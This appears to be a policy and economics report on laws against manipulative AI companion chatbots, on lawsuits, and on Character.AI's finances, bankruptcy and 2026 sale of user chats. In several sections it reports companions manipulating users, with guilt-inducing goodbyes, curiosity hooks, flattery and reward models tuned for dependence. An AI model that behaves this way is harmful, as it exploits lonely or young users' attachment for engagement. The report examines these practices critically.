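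New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), largely removes the advantage a company could gain from not knowing whether a user is a minor. A company may provide features the law calls unsafe only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer more than one method, including one that either avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it generally must delete the information collected for the age check immediately afterwards.

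In Australia, industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 require age assurance for companion chatbots that can produce sexual content or material encouraging self-harm. The main duties began in March 2026 and concern harmful content, so a companion that begs a teenager to stay but never mentions sex or self-harm could still comply.

### Replies that prolong the relationship

Washington's law is the most explicit about dependence. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one. It lists eight, including romantic bonding, encouraging secrecy from parents, promoting exclusive reliance on the companion, and asking for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship.

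Oregon requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent variable rewards that maximise a minor's engagement, and replies meant to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to end a chat or delete the account. New York defines twelve unsafe features, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the companion has human emotions.

The table shows how these laws, as worded, would probably apply to four replies to a minor. No court has interpreted the laws yet.

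| Reply | Washington | Oregon | New York, second law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be so lonely without you," after a goodbye | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| "Wait, there's one more thing," after a goodbye | Probably prohibited | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| "Come back tomorrow if you need comforting" | Prohibited | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| "Did you make up with your sister after last week's row?" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Prohibited |

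Oregon's rule on goodbyes addresses guilt, sympathy and simulated distress, but hints like the one in the second reply work largely through curiosity. The rule would probably not cover the most effective tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested, though it would cover weaker ones.

New York bars a companion from using personal matters that a minor disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This removes most of the long-term memory that companion apps advertise. It could also make a companion less helpful, for example by preventing it from remembering that a boy has panic attacks. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the evidence that this restriction would reduce attachment is weak.

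Some of the new rules may also affect training. Colorado requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a reply to a minor that simulates emotional dependence. The word "optimizing" could plausibly cover training with a reward model that scores clinging replies highly. Tobey and colleagues report that under rules the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, the office would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards, and whether it had fixed problems. A company that had tested its model's replies to goodbyes would then have a much better defence than one that had only written a policy.

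Connecticut's stricter law forbids companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This standard is hard to meet because a persistent user can get most language models to produce harmful responses occasionally. California's legislature passed a similar bill, *AB 1064* (2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1119 was the later compromise.

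### Monitoring dependence

None of the five laws in the first table requires a company to find out whether its users are becoming dependent. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026) comes closer. According to its official digest, from July 2027 a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. It also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors.

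An audit could improve on the companies' own accounts, since outsiders have rarely been able to check their error rates. But the public may learn little from it, because the attorney general can request an audit report only for cause and must then keep it confidential.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed draft rules for human-like AI services. They would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. An app would have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and let users leave without obstruction. If someone stated an intention to attempt suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft would also bar companies from designing apps with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact.

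Most of the draft's duties apply to adults as well as children, unlike the American limits on manipulation. These rules could reach dependent users whom content filters miss, but only if apps closely monitor intimate conversations. The draft would be easier to defend if it required apps to intervene only when users have tried and failed to cut down or are neglecting work and sleep, so that apps left happily attached users alone.

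### What protects adults

An adult using Replika in Washington is entitled to notices that the companion is an AI, and to a crisis referral if he is suicidal. The state's companion law does not prohibit the companion from telling him that it will be miserable if he logs off, because the law's restrictions on manipulative techniques apply only to users under 18.

New York's second law indirectly affects adults who refuse an age check. The company can't give them the restricted features, so they would presumably get a companion that does not flatter them or claim to miss them. Once they pass the check, all of these behaviours become lawful again. The law therefore gives adults a choice, but it bundles the behaviours together, so they have no right to a romantic companion that doesn't also try to keep them up past their bedtime.

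General law can fill part of the gap. Data protection law covers people of all ages, and Italy's Garante used it to fine Luka over its legal basis for using personal data, its privacy notice and its age checks. This gives regulators real leverage, but mostly over how companies handle data rather than how a companion responds when a user says goodbye.

Consumer protection law is more promising because it forbids deceptive or unfair practices whoever the customer is. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that the company hurt children and deceived adults. But these cases take years, and a court would have to decide whether a simulated plea to stay is unfair to an adult who knows it is simulated.

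### Federal proposals

These state laws have no federal equivalent. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age, but it has not become law.

The House of Representatives passed a separate package on children's online safety in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of which dealt with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". In late October, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to Levy.

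### Inquiries and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has investigated the industry but has not made new rules for it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so the companies must answer, but the orders don't forbid anything. Luka, which makes Replika, was not among the seven. Campaign groups had filed a complaint with the FTC in January 2025 accusing Luka of deceptive marketing and of designs that foster dependence, but the agency doesn't have to act on such complaints.

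Families added to the pressure on Character.AI by suing it, arguing that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users of its dangers. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle several of these cases, including the one brought by Sewell Setzer III's mother. They did not disclose the terms. Because these cases were settled before trial, no jury decided whether the app's design had contributed to a death.

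States are now bringing similar claims. Kentucky's suit, filed the same month, relies largely on consumer protection and privacy law. It alleges that Character.AI endangered children while presenting its product as safe. Pennsylvania has sued over characters that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals. The Pennsylvania case has little to do with dependence, but it may be easier to prove, because a character can falsely claim to have a medical licence in a single message.

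New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under the first law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and up to $25,000 per violation under the second. The second law also lets the state ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost the company far more than a fine. In California and Oregon, injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

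### Free speech, privacy and vague definitions

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, and that a state may not dictate what a fictional character says. Character.AI raised a version of this defence in the Garcia case. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled before a trial or an appeal could resolve the question. Her ruling also concerned a claim for damages, not a statute, so it is a limited guide to how courts will treat the new laws.

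The free speech objection is stronger against some rules than others. Preventing an app from using a child's guilt to keep her online looks much like ordinary regulation of sales tactics. New York's restriction on characters that seem alive or express opinions is much harder to defend, because it would affect harmless fiction as well as manipulation. The California and Washington laws and New York's second law have severability clauses, which should preserve the rest of each law if a court strikes down one provision. Gluck notes that Oregon's law has no such clause.

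Privacy objections focus on age checks. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objects that an earlier version of the second New York law defined a minor as someone the company knows to be one, yet required age checks for everyone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes age verification and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. New York's deletion rule and its alternatives to government ID partly address the privacy concern. Parental controls collect less information from adults, but they work only if parents know about the app.

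The most practical problem is vagueness. Gluck told Levy that New York's wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a chatbot tells a girl that the ending of her poem is beautiful, that might be flattery or fair criticism. A cautious company could make its model cold to every child, including those in distress.

Washington avoids some of this by prohibiting only excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". That protects sincere encouragement, but the state may have to show what the company intended. The best evidence would often be internal, such as the instructions to annotators or the signals a reward model was trained to predict.

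## Whether a companion business can afford less dependence

From 2027, several US states will restrict how companion apps may foster emotional dependence in minors, but extending the same protection to adults will be mostly voluntary. Doing so could be expensive, because these apps sell the user's bond with a character, though it could also save money, because long conversations are costly to generate and harmed users may sue. Character.AI's bankruptcy filings contain enough figures to estimate roughly what less chatting would have cost the company.

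### How companion apps earn money

A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes of chat a month as for a hundred hours. If p is the monthly price, h is the hours of chat and c is the inference cost of an hour, the company keeps

p − c·h

before its other costs. Every extra hour lowers this amount, so the most profitable subscriber chats a little and renews for years. Subscriptions reward attachment more than time, because an attached user is reluctant to cancel.

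They can still indirectly reward time spent on the app. On an app with a free message limit, such as Chai, heavy users reach the limit most often. Someone who runs out of messages at midnight while making up with her character after a quarrel has a strong reason to subscribe.

Advertising rewards time directly. If an hour of chat brings in a dollars of advertising, a free user contributes

(a − c)·h.

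Longer chats increase the company's losses as long as an hour of chat costs more to provide than it earns. Once hourly revenue exceeds that cost, every extra hour adds profit, and the company gains from keeping people up late.

In-app purchases depend less on how long users chat than on how they feel at the time. A user might spend $20 on a present for his companion after a five-minute argument. Because intense emotion encourages these purchases, a company could halve the time people spend chatting and still have a financial reason to make companions needy.

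### Why less dependence may cost too much

Meetali Jain complained that Character.AI's age limit left the design unchanged for adults. The limit also left the incentives behind that design unchanged. Suppose a man subscribes to a companion after his divorce, and it encourages him to call his old friends. If this safeguard works, the company may lose him as a customer within six months.

Competition makes it harder for a companion company to reduce dependence. Chai's most successful reward model raised the share of new users still active after a month by 30%, and a company that gives up a gain of that size may fall behind one that doesn't. The market is also growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter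 of 2023. Users who dislike a change can switch apps.

Safeguards would cost a companion company the most if dependent users provide a large share of its income. In free-to-play games, a small minority of players typically accounts for much of the spending. Suppose a tenth of an app's subscribers are dependent, and half of those would leave if their companions stopped clinging. The app would lose 5% of its subscription revenue, which it could probably survive. But if the dependent subscribers also made 60% of all in-app purchases, it would lose 30% of that income as well. No companion company appears to have published how much of its revenue comes from dependent users, which is one of the most important figures for judging whether it can afford safeguards.

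### Why it may be affordable

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, argued in a 2024 TED talk that developers should optimise companions for human flourishing rather than engagement. Replika's daily rewards and relationship levels fit poorly with that principle. But one commercial argument for following it is that people keep paying for products they think are good for them and cancel those that make them feel used.

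The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues partly support this argument. Needy and coercive replies drew only one or two extra messages from users, and made people who read them more inclined to quit. An app that drops these replies therefore loses very little, and may keep some subscribers who would otherwise have left.

The most effective tactic, hinting that the companion has "one more thing" to say, did not carry this penalty, so a company interested only in profit would keep it. The participants were also reading about somebody else's companion, whereas a user who has talked to the same character for a year might take "I'll miss you" as a reason to stay subscribed.

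There is better evidence that long chats don't necessarily produce loyal customers. Among Chai's reward models, the one for longer conversations improved retention the least. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the extra appeal of relationship-seeking models had worn off by the twentieth session.

For a subscription business, even small changes in cancellations matter a lot. If n people subscribe each month and a share k of subscribers cancels each month, the number of subscribers eventually settles at

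N = n / k.

If a service gains 10,000 subscribers a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month, it levels off at 100,000 subscribers. Suppose companions that don't press users to stay when they say goodbye attract 5% fewer new subscribers, but people trust them more and monthly cancellations fall to 9%. The total then rises to about 105,600. If cancellations instead rise to 11% because more people no longer need a companion, the total falls to about 86,400. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute is largely about whether the cancellation rate would rise or fall, which a company could measure.

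A safer product should also reduce legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed its shortage of cash on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Legal risk gives companies a good commercial reason to protect minors but a much weaker one to protect adults, because most of the new rules on manipulation don't cover adults. A company could avoid much of the risk by excluding children effectively, without changing its characters.

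### What Character.AI earned and spent

Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive, gave the court a sworn account of the company's finances on 13 October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) covers his figures on users, revenue and losses. The figures for compute and pay come from reporting by the news site 404 Media, which Bot Mutiny summarises.

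| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 12 million |
| Average time spent by active users | About 120 minutes a day |
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Compute, January–August 2026 | $56.1 million (about $7.0 million a month) |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $19.7 million (about $2.5 million a month) |
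| Operating loss | $8–9 million a month |

Subscriptions and advertising add up to all of August's $5.3 million in revenue. Character.AI also introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, so these either earned very little or are included in the subscription or advertising figure.

With 12 million users, the monthly compute bill came to about 58 cents per user, while subscriptions brought in 23 cents and advertising 21 cents. The company therefore lost money on the average user, even before paying salaries.

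The cost of an hour is harder to estimate. If all 12 million people chatted for two hours every day in August, they spent about 744 million hours on the app, and each hour cost roughly 0.9 cents in compute and earned roughly 0.3 cents from advertising. The true figures are probably higher, because many monthly users don't open the app every day. But however many hours people spent, compute cost 2.8 times as much as advertising brought in, so an extra hour of free chat almost certainly lost money on average.

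A subscription can cover the inference cost of even very heavy use. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 4 cents, over four times the estimate above. She would cost the company $2.40 a month at two hours a day and $9.60 at eight. Inference cost therefore gives the company hardly any reason to discourage heavy use by subscribers, although it does give it a reason to discourage heavy use by people who pay nothing.

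At that assumed price, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 people, or just over 2% of monthly users, so subscription revenue depends on a small group. Some will be contented hobbyists who want faster replies, and others will be dependent. We can't tell from the accounts how many are in each group.

The financial incentive to limit free use may not last either. Character.AI's advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026. Its monthly compute bill fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. If these trends continued for a couple of years at this or a similar company, free chat would earn more than it cost, and the company would profit more the longer free users chatted.

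### If users chatted a quarter less

Suppose Character.AI had trained its characters to accept goodbyes and total chat time had fallen by 25%. If compute and advertising fell in proportion, the monthly effect would be

0.25 × $7.0 million − 0.25 × $2.5 million ≈ $1.1 million.

The company would have been $1.1 million a month better off, as long as its subscribers stayed. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million, so losing about 40% of that revenue would have cancelled the gain.

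This calculation uses the average compute bill for January to August, although August's bill was probably lower because costs were falling. It also leaves out the cost of the extra training, which should be modest for a company that already adapts its own models. Its most doubtful assumption is that all compute spending varies with the amount of chat. Some compute is used to train models, generate videos or keep servers ready for busy hours, and the company may have signed contracts for capacity it must pay for even if it goes unused.

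Let C, A and S be monthly compute, advertising revenue and subscription revenue. If chat falls by a fraction f, a share v of compute varies with chat, and a share q of subscription revenue leaves, the gain is

G = f(vC − A) − qS.

| Share of compute that varies with chat | Monthly gain with no lost subscriptions | Subscription loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.13 million | 40% |
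| 75% | $0.69 million | 25% |
| 50% | $0.25 million | 9% |
| 25% | −$0.19 million | None needed |

Below about 36%, the company loses money even if every subscriber stays, because it forgoes more advertising revenue than it saves on compute. The 40% figure is therefore close to a best case. A more cautious estimate is that Character.AI could have afforded to lose between a tenth and a quarter of its subscription revenue.

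In the best case, Character.AI would still have lost $7 million to $8 million a month. Even with free compute, it would have lost $1 million to $2 million a month. Less dependence therefore would not have made the company profitable, but probably wouldn't have ruined it either.

The calculation also counts less chat as less dependence, which may be wrong. In 2026 Character.AI tightened the limits on free use, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*. Such a limit reduces chat time and the company's inference costs, but a user who spends the afternoon waiting for her allowance to reset is as dependent as before, and may be about to subscribe.

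### Fewer users and more subscription revenue

Character.AI's recent history may appear to show that a companion company can do without some of its most vulnerable users. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, while reported monthly users fell from about 20 million to 12 million over roughly the same period. For most of the last year, the company kept known minors out of open-ended chat.

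But too many other things could have changed the number of users or subscribers, and several happened at once. Adams credited the rise in subscriptions to "increased marketing and other efforts". Stricter limits on free use may have pushed people to pay. The company also filled the app with advertisements, added filters and age checks, and replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media found that Reddit users almost unanimously hated the new models. Lawsuits brought bad publicity throughout.

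Total chat time may not have fallen at all. DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site, gives older figures of more than 20 million monthly users and 75 minutes a day. Multiplying users by minutes gives

20 million × 75 = 1.50 billion,

12 million × 120 = 1.44 billion.

These are rough indicators, because the figures come from different sources and Adams did not say whether his average dates from before or after the removal of minors' chats. If the figures are even roughly comparable, Character.AI lost two-fifths of its users but almost none of its chat time. The simplest explanation is that casual users left and devoted ones stayed, which would mean the company's income had come to rely more on heavy users.

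It would also mean that the compute bill fell mostly for reasons other than people chatting less. Adams attributed the savings to cheaper hardware and to Character.AI's switch from building its own models to post-training openly available ones. Futurism dates that switch to after Google's 2024 deal with the company. Character.AI kept control of post-training, so it could still have taught its characters to accept goodbyes.

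The figures support only one modest conclusion, that ending open-ended chat for declared minors did not cause an obvious collapse in the company's subscription revenue. That revenue was at its peak in August 2026, nine months after the change. This is plausible because teenagers have less money to spend than adults. We can't tell how much advertising revenue the company lost when it ended those chats, or how many minors kept chatting by claiming to be adults.

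The accounts can't show what training to reduce dependence would have cost either. One of the Reddit posts 404 Media lists is titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". Making a product worse may well reduce dependence on it, but it also drives away people who enjoyed it harmlessly.

### How Replika and Talkie differ

Neither Luka, which makes Replika, nor MiniMax, which owns Talkie, appears to have published the running costs and hours of chat needed for the same calculation. MiniMax also develops language models, so Talkie is hard to judge from the whole company's results. Still, the way each app charges suggests how it would fare.

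Replika earns much of its money from subscriptions. It has no advertising revenue to lose, so A in the formula above is zero, and any compute saved by shorter chats adds to profit as long as subscribers stay. The incentive to shorten chats is strongest for the lifetime subscriptions that Luka sold for about $300. Once someone has paid, each further evening of chat costs Luka money and earns nothing unless the user also buys extras.

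Luka, which makes Replika, depends heavily on users' feelings for their companions. Its paid features include romantic settings, and many users demanded refunds when it removed erotic roleplay in 2023. They might have accepted a companion that stayed affectionate but ended conversations at night, though Luka hasn't published a test of one.

Talkie is in a less favourable position because its users would see fewer advertisements if chats were shorter, and fewer visits would mean fewer chances to sell them collectable cards. MiniMax develops its own models and may be able to serve chats cheaply, which would weaken the main financial reason to keep them short. MiniMax probably has more to lose than Luka from safeguards that reduce chat time, while Luka probably has more to lose from safeguards that make companions less intimate.

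### The bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Koebler concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed to the company's failure, but that the business would have been "wildly unsustainable" even without them. The figures support this. Spending on everything other than compute and pay, including marketing and lawyers, was roughly $4 million to $5 million a month, and the company would still have lost money without any of it.

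Larger AI companies also spend more than they earn on chatbots, but they can raise new money or draw on their other businesses, and Character.AI could do neither. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared off investors, and Adams told the court that many employees left because they doubted the company would survive. DoNews reports that none of 28 potential buyers wanted to take over the whole business. It also reports that shortly before the bankruptcy, Disney hired Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, and about 65 technical staff, leaving the company with just over 20 people.

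The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company can keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the app would keep running for now but would close if nobody offered to take it over.

That warning exposed a risk that none of the safeguards addresses. If the app had closed, as many as 12 million people would have lost their characters within weeks, including some who had talked to the same one every night for years. Replika's users grieved when one update merely changed their companions' behaviour, whereas a closure would have removed companions altogether. A company that encourages attachment arguably should plan for failure, for example by setting money aside for a gradual closure with support for users. A company losing $8 million a month could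 hardly afford that, though a profitable one could do it cheaply.

Disney made an opening offer of $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology, but it did not want the app. On 14 November Character.AI named an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. It offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the owner's identity secret. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI reveal it, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

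### The dispute over users' chats

The app's new owner would also receive what users had told their characters. State attorneys general objected, and 42 of them had joined the case by late November.

The company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for any transfer of user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The deal with Smirks and Pangs then depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). On 18 November the US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman.

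On 20 November the states also asked the judge to exclude some sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026) supports the states in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, arguing that deleting a child's messages doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. There is a precedent for this remedy. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13.

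Character.AI replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

This argument is serious for attached users. If a buyer received the characters without the chats, the characters would keep their names but lose their history with each user. Destroying the models could suddenly change every character's personality. The states' strictest remedy would protect privacy but do some harm to the people most dependent on the app.

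But the argument applies only to people who still use Character.AI. According to Rijo, another court filing says the service has about 163 million current and past users, compared with 12 million a month now. Someone who confided in a character in 2023 and then deleted the app gains nothing when a new owner receives her messages. The court could allow active users' chats to be transferred, let those users refuse, and order the company to delete inactive users' chats. Character.AI already lets people export their data or delete their accounts, but this helps only people who remember that they have an account.

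### The December auction

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash. Character.AI values the bid, including other consideration, at more than $32 million. The runner-up, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration and will buy the app if the winning deal falls through, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). At least two bidders therefore thought the app was worth far more than the opening price, despite its losses.

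The purchase covers the brand, the website and mobile apps, the AI models, and user accounts and chats, except those of users the company knows to be under 18. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) also lists 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure in the sale. Disney won its separate licence for $20 million. Faisal reports that the licence includes training and safety code but no user data or finished models.

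As of 6 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month.

If the sale goes through, the new owner will have paid about as much in cash as the app was losing every three months. It will need to cut costs or raise revenue quickly, and the easiest ways are probably to limit free chat further, show more ads and sell more extras. Shorter conversations could also save compute, but designing characters that let users end a conversation takes careful testing, and the saving is uncertain. Character.AI's announcement said Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards" but did not mention dependence.
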